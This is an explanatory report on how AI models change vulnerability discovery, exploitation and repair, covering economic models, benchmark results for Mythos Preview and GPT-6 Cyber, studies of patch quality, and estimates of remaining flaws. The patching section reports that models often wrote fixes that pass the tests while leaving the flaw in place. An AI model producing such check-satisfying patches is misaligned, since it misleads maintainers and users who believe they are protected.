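Faghani adds two ways overload makes each waiting flaw more dangerous. A team with too many reports gets worse at sorting them, so urgent flaws wait behind trivial ones. AI also shortens the time attackers need to build an exploit. If a fix takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, users are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the time to build the exploit to 5 days, they are exposed for 25.

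The model then links the systems into a network. A compromised system can infect its neighbours, and neighbours with more unrepaired flaws are more susceptible. Roughly, an attack dies out if each compromised system infects fewer than one other before defenders isolate it. Formally, the overall strength of spread times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections must be below the rate of recovery. This threshold assumes that the backlog of unrepaired flaws stays fixed while the attack spreads. Faster repair makes systems less susceptible, and segmentation, which divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them, weakens the connections.

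Faghani simulated 260 systems over 70 time steps and compared these defences. The abstract emphasises that segmentation can work better than faster repair in networks with a few highly connected hubs. But the reported results for such a network, with discovery at eight times its normal rate, point the other way:

| Defence | Size of the cascade |
|---|---|
| None | 0.838 |
| Connections weakened by 60% | 0.790 |
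| Repair capacity doubled | 0.587 |
| Both | 0.548 |

The formula for susceptibility helps explain this. At the average backlogs Faghani reports, doubling repair weakens the spread along each connection about as much as segmentation does. It also makes direct attacks less likely to succeed, while segmentation has little effect on their chance of success.

These results are not a sound basis for setting budgets, because the numbers are all synthetic. The modelled organisation also loses quickly whatever it does. Even with both defences, attackers compromised a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within about two and a half time steps. Faghani presents the results as a qualitative check on how the model behaves. The condition that repair must keep up with the long-run flow of findings is more reliable, because it does not depend on particular numbers.

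### What a shipped fix costs

Repair capacity in these models is a single number, but it stands for several kinds of work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of dealing with flaws into five parts:

1. generating candidates, which are suspicions that a flaw may exist
2. validating them, which includes reproducing the flaw and removing duplicates
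3. proving that the flaw matters, where this is necessary to set priorities
4. preparing a patch with tests and an explanation
5. prioritising, reviewing and releasing the fix

The cost per validated finding is the cost of the first two parts divided by the number of candidates that turn out to be real. The cost of an accepted fix also includes preparing, reviewing and releasing it. The term "Bugonomics" refers to the study of how the value of vulnerabilities changes as these costs change.

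Their main example is a two-week search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, which yielded 22 vulnerabilities. The search's cost is not public, so Pesoli and colleagues assume it was between $5,000 and $20,000. If an expert takes between half an hour and two hours to validate each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, validation costs another $5,600 to $56,000. They offer these figures only as a rough guide.

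A cheaper search might help only a little. Suppose, using numbers within those ranges, that the search costs $10,000 and each of the 112 reports takes an hour to validate at $150. Each genuine vulnerability then costs about $1,220 to find and validate. If patching and reviewing it takes another eight hours at the same rate, the total is about $2,420. A free search would reduce that by only 19%. The exact percentage depends on the assumed hours, which AI can also reduce, for example by supplying a small test case that reproduces the flaw.

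Attackers don't have to patch anything, but they still have to build an exploit. Finding candidate bugs more cheaply does not make every later step of an attack equally cheap. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections. In 2024, Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. Those prices are for exclusive, reliable access to a well-defended device, so they are a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary bug.

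Much of the burden on volunteer maintainers is unpaid time. Pesoli and colleagues propose that organisations which search open-source code should also validate their findings and write the patches. They would measure success by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. The equations are a form of accounting and do not predict how buyers and sellers will behave, but they show why the number of candidate vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how much safer software has become.

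### When attackers multiply

Attackers also copy one another, so a flaw may attract more of them the longer it stays open. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this with a branching process, which describes a population in which each member can produce others. In the model, each active attacker attracts new ones at a certain rate and leaves after exploiting the flaw. Defenders have to discover the flaw and then patch it, and patches wait in a queue.

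The main result is that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. If attacker activity grows by 20% a month but defenders patch only 10% of open flaws each month, attacks on each remaining flaw increase faster than the number of remaining flaws falls. The average number of exploits per flaw then grows without limit, even though most flaws cause little trouble.

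A simplified formula shows how the defensive rates combine. Let λ be the growth rate of attacker activity, δ the rate at which defenders discover flaws and μ the rate at which they patch them. The average factor by which attacker activity grows before the patch is ready is

δ/(δ − λ) × μ/(μ − λ).

For λ = 0.5, δ = 1 and μ = 0.75, the average is 2 × 3 = 6. Doubling the discovery rate reduces it to 4, and doubling the patching rate reduces it to 3. Speeding up patching helps more because it is slower than discovery. If λ rose to 0.75, the formula would no longer apply and the average would be infinite.

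Cosandal and colleagues derive a formula that contains the same factor, with two changes. Their growth rate is the rate at which attackers attract others minus the rate at which they exploit the flaw and leave. Their patching rate is also net, because new flaws use up part of the patching capacity. The expected number of exploits also depends on other terms in the formula. In their baseline example, it is 34, while the factor is 10.

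They also show that the best split of a fixed defensive budget makes the discovery rate equal to the net patching rate. With a total budget of 0.7 and new flaws arriving at a rate of 0.3, defenders should put 0.5 into patching and 0.2 into discovery, since 0.3 of the patching only keeps up with new flaws.

The threshold depends on the assumption that attackers never lose interest. Cosandal and colleagues also analyse a version in which interest fades. In that version, the expected number of exploits is always finite but can still be large. With the parameters from one of their examples, the formula allows up to about 148 exploits per flaw.

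Another assumption is that delays follow an exponential distribution, which makes very long ones rare. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024 and found that very long delays were much more common than this distribution predicts. If delays have tails that heavy and attacker interest never fades, any positive growth rate makes the expected number of exploits infinite, however quickly defenders usually work. In practice, the flaws left open longest may account for much of the damage. The measured delays end when maintainers fix a flaw, so the patch gap adds further delay.

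### What happens if AI speeds up both sides

Cosandal and colleagues warn that equal improvements in attack and defence can increase the number of exploits. In their example, AI doubles the rates at which flaws attract attackers, are discovered and are patched. The expected number of exploits rises from 34 to infinity because attacker growth increases from 0.15 to 0.55, overtaking the discovery rate, which increases only from 0.25 to 0.5.

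Attacker growth more than triples because the example doesn't change the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and move on. If AI doubled that rate as well, the same formula would give about 7 exploits, fewer than in the baseline. If AI also doubled the rate at which new flaws appear, the number would be 34 again, because everything would happen twice as fast. The warning therefore depends on which activities AI accelerates, and nobody has measured that well enough to choose between these cases.

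Yun and colleagues reach a milder conclusion with a different model. They quadruple the rates at which flaws arrive, attackers exploit them and defenders patch them. The usual size of the backlog stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. Attackers exploit about 41% of the flaws in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the assumption that four times as many flaws arrive. That many could arrive if AI writes four times as much code of the same quality. But if AI only finds existing flaws sooner, the increase cannot last. When defenders do not speed up at all, attackers exploit about two-thirds of the flaws.

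Faster defence may also deter attackers. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan model a defender who chooses how quickly to discover flaws and how quickly to repair a system after a break-in. The attacker sees these choices, then decides how much effort to spend. Attacking stops being worthwhile once the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches a threshold. This threshold is higher when the attacker has more to gain or is better at searching, and lower when searching is more expensive.

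If the product of the two rates is a quarter of the threshold, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling one rate reduces this to 29%, and doubling both reduces it to zero. So quick recovery, normally a way of managing attacks, can also prevent them by making them unprofitable. In this model, the defender gains even if AI doubles the attacker's skill at searching along with both defensive rates, because the product rises fourfold but the threshold only doubles. If AI also halves the attacker's costs, the threshold rises fourfold too, and the defender no longer gains.

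This kind of deterrence works best against criminals who want money and can choose among many victims. An intelligence service that needs access to one particular network may value that access so highly that no affordable defence would deter it.

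## Experiments on what AI systems find, exploit and repair

The rates in the mathematical models depend partly on what AI systems can do, and researchers have tested that in some detail. Their tests often combine several abilities in one number, though. For the flaw in the invented image library, there would be four separate tasks:

- finding the flaw: noticing the missing check, given only the library's code
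- reproducing it: making the library crash, given a description of the flaw
- exploiting it: turning the crash into control of the computer despite its defences
- repairing it: changing the code so that no picture can trigger the flaw and ordinary pictures still open

An AI system may find, exploit and repair vulnerabilities with very different levels of skill. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues note in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that all 112 reports from Anthropic's search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 described real bugs, but the same model produced only two working exploits.

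Reproduction is the easiest task to test because the testers already know the answer. CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 old flaws, gives the system a description of each flaw and checks whether it can trigger a crash. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, the best systems now score about as high as CyberGym allows. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that such a crash shows only that a flaw is real and reachable. An attacker may still be unable to use the flaw to do harm.

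### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview mostly on widely used open-source programs that people had already searched hard for flaws. For each run, they put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Copies of the model worked on different files, and another copy screened their reports. The researchers concentrated on memory flaws, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. They had no equivalent check for logic flaws, such as a way to bypass a login page, so those results are less certain.

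A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is a better guide to the cost of a search. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Nobody had published these flaws, so Mythos Preview cannot have memorised them from its training data. This makes them a better test than published flaws, whose details may be widely available online.

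The figure of thousands of serious flaws is partly an extrapolation. By April, contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculate that, if the rest are similar, the total includes over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. By then, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so outsiders could examine very few.

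The model also built exploits without human help. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a server running a certain file-sharing service. The researchers say that, from reading the code, they might have expected a standard defence to block this attack. The working exploit showed that the defence did not apply, which is one reason defenders want models that can write exploits.

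In a separate test, the researchers gave the model 100 Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 that already had fixes. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of them. Prior knowledge may have helped a little, since the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs of old Linux flaws.

Mythos Preview could not exploit the Linux kernel remotely, even after several thousand scans. It also could not exploit a flaw it found in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. That program was written in a memory-safe language, but the flaw was in one of the unsafe operations that such programs cannot avoid.

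### How much better it was than earlier models

Two academic tests from the spring of 2026 measure exploitation separately from discovery by telling the model about the flaw in advance. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other open-source programs. Together with Anthropic's own tests, they give this comparison:

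| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws, from several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Complete takeovers, from one run at each of about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

The tests were easier than real attacks in some ways. The Firefox test left out the browser's process isolation, and ExploitGym's standard version switches off common defences. ExploitBench keeps V8's own isolation on, which makes 21 out of 41 perhaps the most impressive result in the table. In other ways the tests were harder. ExploitGym allowed only two hours per flaw and estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws are exploitable at all, so 157 is about a quarter of the exploitable ones. The model also broke into another 69 targets through a flaw other than the one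 in the task. Cheng and colleagues leave these out of the main count, though they would be just as useful to an attacker.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whole attacks. It first used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

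Nobody was defending that network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has a way in. The model at first failed a second exercise, based on an industrial site, because it got stuck on the office computers. Epoch AI notes that the version Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing's members later completed the exercise in three of ten attempts.

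Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from about the same time, was about three months ahead. The jump in exploitation ability is therefore hard to dispute, though its exact size is uncertain.

It is much less clear how far Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws, because no public test of discovery still had room for improvement. Epoch AI instead counted the high and critical vulnerabilities in catalogue entries from 21 notable organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone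 had spent that much on running them. The startup AISLE reports that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is easier than finding it.

The evidence that gives the most reason for scepticism comes from curl, a data-transfer library that people and AI tools had already examined very closely. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and reported four others that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools had.

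In Anthropic's test with 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes at the two mildest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595 in the same number of runs. This suggests that Mythos Preview is about twice as good at finding bugs, although each of its runs may have cost more. The improvement is small compared with the increase from two Firefox exploits to 181. Epoch AI thinks the main practical gain in discovery may be that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves defenders a lot of checking.

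### GPT-6 Cyber and its Critical rating

*A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) describes how OpenAI tested its newest security model in an automated system that searches for flaws, confirms them, tries to exploit them and writes patches. In one run on the Linux kernel, the system confirmed 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploited flaw. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that at least ten of the exploitation techniques were new.

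All 948 exploits turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine, so an attacker would first need to gain that access some other way. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 flaws with the same harness, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The newer model exploited 5.7 times as many, but the models also had to find the flaws themselves, so the older model may have exploited fewer because it found fewer. Giving both models the same 1,724 flaws would test exploitation separately from search.

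ExploitGym comes closer to doing that. In OpenAI's run, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 17.5%, but that is comparable only if OpenAI used the same two-hour limit and settings. GPT-6 Cyber is based on a general model, GPT-6 Astra. A Korean summary of the launch, *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), reports that a version of Astra that refused fewer requests scored 42.4%. Astra also solved more problems than GPT-6 Cyber in a test by Irregular, an outside security company. So the specialised training improved results on ExploitGym but not on Irregular's test, and most of the ability was already in the general model.

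Both models' "Critical" rating is one level above "High" on OpenAI's scale, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) explains. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, a model can reach High if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. To reach Critical, it must be able to do this for many such systems without step-by-step human direction. As an example of the kind of result that counts towards Critical, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found an unknown memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran its own code on the server.

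The rating is a judgement about a threshold, and OpenAI reached it cautiously. In August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That is a weaker claim than saying the abilities had been demonstrated, but by November the Linux results made the difference seem fairly unimportant for GPT-6 Cyber.

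### Whether the patches hold

Automatic repair was a main aim of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, about four-fifths, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. A patch counted if the inputs known to trigger the flaw no longer did so and the program still passed its tests.

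A patch can meet that standard without removing the flaw. Suppose someone reports the image library's flaw with a picture file that lists its width as 65,536 pixels. A patch that rejects only that width would stop the reported crash, and every ordinary picture would still open, but an attacker might still take over the computer with a file that lists a width of 65,537 pixels.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password used a stricter standard. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel. The flaws had become public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the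 fixes in training. The researchers varied how much help the models got, from a single attempt, to retries with a checking tool, to free exploration.

Both models had a low success rate. Roughly half of the patches failed, going by the title of Bressers's (2026) interview with one of the researchers, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Sometimes they subtly changed how the program behaved. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix the original.

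That conclusion is probably too pessimistic for ordinary flaws. The researchers deliberately chose flaws with complicated official fixes and gave the models incomplete or incorrect information in some prompts. A single missing check like the one in the image library should be much easier to repair. Both models tested are also older than GPT-6 Cyber. However, AI models did most of the grading, and people stepped in when those models disagreed, so the graders may have missed some bad patches.

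If half of all attempts to fix a flaw fail and reviewers notice every failure, a team that can make 40 attempts a week ships only 20 fixes. A failure that nobody notices is worse, because users install the update and believe they are safe, while attackers can study the published change to find the flaw.

For this reason the companies still rely on people to check AI-written patches. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026), OpenAI's researchers reviewed the Linux findings before passing them on, and the company sent maintainers candidate patches for 304 critical ones. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme for open-source projects, security engineers review findings before maintainers see them. Mierczuk and colleagues nevertheless use two patches from that programme as a case study in the limits of AI-written fixes. Pesoli and colleagues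 recommend counting accepted fixes, but even that count would be more useful if it also showed how many later needed a second fix.

### How many flaws a search misses

A defender who wants to remove nearly every flaw needs to know a search's recall, the share of existing flaws that it finds. The number of findings is not enough to calculate recall, since a search that finds 100 flaws has a recall of 91% if the program contained 110 and 1% if it contained 10,000. A low rate of false alarms does not show that recall is high either, because a search can be right about every flaw it reports and still miss nearly all the others. For example, Mythos Preview may have found only one vulnerability in curl because almost none were left, or because it misses the same ones as earlier tools.

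Researchers can estimate a search's recall by secretly planting flaws in a program. Suppose they plant 50, and the search finds 40 of them along with 120 natural flaws. Recall on the planted flaws is 80%. If the natural flaws are equally hard to find, the program had about 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150 of them, and about 30 remain. With only 50 planted flaws, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90% due to chance alone, so between 13 and 61 natural flaws could remain.

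The bigger problem is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Natural flaws in old software have survived years of searching, while planted ones are usually modelled on known flaws. DARPA's contest shows how applying the success rate for planted flaws to real ones can mislead. If the systems had also found four-fifths of the real flaws, the 18 they found would imply a total of about 22, leaving only four undiscovered. Few people would believe that about a collection of large open-source programs, especially after what newer models found in 2026.

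Flaws that become public later avoid this problem because they are real. Researchers can take last year's version of a program, run a model whose training ended before then, and count how many of the flaws disclosed since then it finds. The model must have no internet access, or it may look up the answers. Mierczuk and colleagues had to exclude patching attempts for this reason. OpenAI has published one small result of this type for dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use. Its Codex Security tool had independently flagged code patterns matching four of the six vulnerabilities that a later release fixed. This is a recall of 67%, but with only six flaws, the true figure could be from about 22% to 96%.

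Testing a search against later disclosures also tends to overstate how well it works, because disclosures include only flaws that somebody found, and those are probably easier to find than the ones still hidden. If other people found those flaws with similar AI models, the test mostly measures how much the models agree.

Researchers can also compare two searches of the same program, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one search finds *A* flaws, another finds *B*, and *m* are in both, then the first search's recall is about *m*/*B* and the total number of flaws is about *AB*/*m*. For example, if the searches find 100 and 80 flaws, with 40 in common, the first search's recall is about 50% and the program has about 200 flaws.

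For Linux, this method estimates the share of flaws found by searchers other than OpenAI. If a third of the flaws that OpenAI's system found were already under discussion, then other searchers had found roughly a third of the flaws of that kind. Estimating the share that OpenAI's system found would require knowing how many of the flaws found by others it also found.

The fish method assumes that the two searches are independent, which is doubtful when both use language models trained on similar data. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they have found all of a program's flaws. For example, if a program has 60 easy flaws that every model finds and 1,000 hard ones that no current model finds, two searches would return the same 60, and the formula would estimate the total at 60.

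A later search with a better tool can show that an earlier one missed flaws. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, which Anthropic's models had searched earlier in the year. Some of those flaws may be in code that Mozilla added after the earlier searches, but those searches missed at least as many flaws as there are older ones among the 81.

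## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Fixing the 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found makes Firefox much safer if it had about a hundred before the fixes, but hardly safer if it had ten thousand. In 2014 the security researcher Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities in software are typically sparse or dense. Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, pointed out that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of six thousand has no detectable value.

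Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough to buy them all. He proposed that the US government offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability on the market, then publish what it bought. High prices would draw more people into the search, and publication would make adversaries' stockpiles worthless. If flaws were dense, the plan would only cost taxpayers money and overwhelm software companies with repairs. The big AI searches of 2026 are a similar bet that flaws are scarce, but they use model time to find flaws rather than money to buy them.

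### Two studies of old operating systems

Ten years before Geer's proposal, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for evidence that finding flaws uses them up. The study followed single releases of a program, such as the 1996 release of Windows NT 4.0, each with a fixed set of flaws. As people find and patch those flaws, fewer remain, so discoveries should slow down. If a release starts with N flaws and each has the same chance *b* of discovery per month, the expected number of discoveries per month after *t* months is N*b*e^(−*bt*). Fitting this curve to the dates of real discoveries gives an estimate of N. If discoveries do not slow down at all, N is effectively infinite.

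Rescorla took the dates from a public vulnerability database and fitted both this curve and a straight line. The table below gives the straight-line results. Its last column is the probability of a trend at least that strong, in either direction, if the true rate were constant.

| Release | Flaws | Change in discoveries per quarter | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
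| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

None of these trends is statistically significant. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, and only 1999, of the years 1997 to 2000, showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. Three of the four trends point downwards, and it is hard to distinguish a slow decline from no decline with a few dozen flaws over a few years.

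*Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, answered in 2006 with better data on a single system. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority, and they traced 140 flaws through the source code's history to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 were already in the May 1998 version, where the study began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second, a significant fall. The fall was slow, since half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find. Only one of seven statistical models fitted the data acceptably. Its estimate was that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end of the study, which implies that about 42 remained.

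In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, the number of flaws per line of code fell over time. They acknowledge that some of this fall is due to people having had less time to find the flaws in recent releases.

None of these studies measures search effort. Reports can fall because people lose interest in a program, and they can hold steady while flaws run out if more people join the search. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of people making them. The searchers' tools matter too. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found dates from around the start of Ozment and Schechter's study, and people missed it throughout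 the study and for two decades afterwards. The estimate of 42 remaining flaws probably reflects what people could find in 2005 more than how many flaws OpenBSD had.

### How often two people find the same flaw

If flaws are sparse, two people who search the same program should often find the same ones. Rediscovery rates are therefore indirect evidence of how common flaws are, and two studies from 2017 reported quite different rates.

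*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, draws on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. It estimates that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter would last less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

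In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 reported flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for the two browsers because it included duplicates from automatic tests or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

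The studies differ partly because they looked at different kinds of flaws. The RAND collection held flaws that someone had turned into exploits and kept secret, and more than half were still publicly unknown. Reported flaws probably include many easy-to-find ones that several people noticed. Finders also tend to look in the same places at the same time. The Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other.

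The two studies also covered very different time windows. In the RAND data, as CyberScoop reported, outsiders had found 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Once a flaw is reported, other people have much less time to find it, because a fix soon removes it from the current version. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. Herr and colleagues therefore measured how often a second person finds a flaw before it is fixed, while Ablon and Bogart measured how long a flaw stays secret. Both studies probably underestimate how often flaws are rediscovered, because neither count includes rediscoveries that an intelligence agency keeps secret.

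These rates affect whether it is worth finding and reporting flaws at all. Rescorla compared two choices for someone who has just found one. Reporting it leads to a fix, but also to attacks on people who have not installed the fix, at a cost P. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless someone malicious rediscovers the flaw. If that happens, with probability *p*, there are secret attacks at a cost S, followed by the public ones. Reporting is the better choice if

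*p* × (S + P) > P.

If *p*, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, is 5.7%, secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much damage as public ones to justify reporting. At 12.7% they would have to do about seven times as much, and at 40% one and a half times as much. AI probably raises *p*, since other people were already discussing a third of the Linux flaws that OpenAI's system found. Automatic updates also reduce the damage from public attacks. So even someone who accepted Rescorla's argument in 2004 would have good reason to support reporting now, at least for software that updates itself.

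### Estimating what nobody has found

A more direct approach is to compare two searches of the same program. In the earlier example, the searches found 100 and 80 flaws, with 40 in common, which gave an estimated total of 200. Together they found 140 different flaws, so about 60 would remain.

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed using this method, called capture-recapture, to settle whether flaws are sparse or dense. In his example, a biologist marks 41 frogs, catches 62 a week later, and finds marks on six of them. The simple formula gives about 424 frogs. A corrected version, which works better for small samples, adds one to each number before calculating and subtracts one at the end, which gives 377. The result is fragile because so few marked frogs were recaptured. Finding five instead of six would raise the corrected estimate to 440, and finding seven would lower it to 330.

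The method assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch, but some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each with an 80% chance of turning up in any one search, and 300 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Each of two searches finds about 80 easy flaws and 30 hard ones, or 110 in all. About 67 flaws turn up in both searches, and 64 of those are easy. The formula gives a total of 110 × 110 ÷ 67, or about 181 flaws, although the program has 400. The easy flaws inflate the overlap, which makes the estimate too low and wrongly suggests that few flaws remain.

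The estimate drops further if both searches miss the same kinds of flaws, as two similar AI models might. It can also be too high, if the two searches concentrate on different parts of the program and so find few of the same flaws.

Geer describes a partial remedy from research on software design reviews, which groups flaws by difficulty and estimates each group separately. In the example, this gives exactly the right totals, with 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100 easy flaws and 30 × 30 ÷ 3 = 300 hard ones. But the method requires knowing which flaws are hard, and the estimate for the hard group depends on an overlap of only three flaws.

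Another method requires only one searcher. If a biologist removes 78 frogs from a pond and, with equal effort, removes 57 a week later, the pond held about 78² ÷ (78 − 57), or 290, at the start. Fixing a flaw likewise removes it, so Geer suggested applying this method to the OpenBSD study. The study's two halves produced 58 and 28 reports, which imply an original total of about 112 flaws, with some 26 left. Ozment and Schechter's model put the remainder at 42, so two reasonable methods produced quite different estimates from the same reports. Both methods require constant search effort, which makes them useless for a year like 2026.

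### Mozilla's case that defects are finite

Mozilla claimed in April 2026 that the defects in software like Firefox are finite and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Fuzzers miss flaws that an expert can find by reading the code, so attackers could gain an advantage by putting months of expert work into finding just one of them. According to Mozilla, Mythos Preview can find every category and complexity of flaw that people can, and attackers lose that advantage once finding any flaw takes little effort.

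This would not help much if later models could find kinds of flaws that no one has imagined. Mozilla doubts that they will, because an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model found. Firefox's complexity is also limited, and its design is modular so that people can reason about whether it is correct.

Any program has a finite number of flaws, but Mozilla's evidence gives weaker support to the claim that defenders can find them all. A model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss many individual flaws, just as a proofreader who knows every spelling rule still misses typos. Böhme and Falk's work on fuzzing also showed how much effort it can take to find the last few. Even so, Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

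### What the Firefox counts show

If the stock of flaws in Firefox is running out, later searches should find fewer of them unless the tools improve or developers add new flaws. These are the main counts from 2026:

| Source of the count | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Fixes from the search with Opus 4.6, in Firefox 148 | 22 |
| Fixes from the first search with Mythos Preview, in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| All security fixes in April | 423 |
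| All flaws fixed in Firefox 158, 13 October | 77 |
| All flaws fixed in Firefox 159, late October | 167 |
| New high-severity flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber | 81 |

*Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) gives the figure for version 158, and *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) gives the one for version 159.

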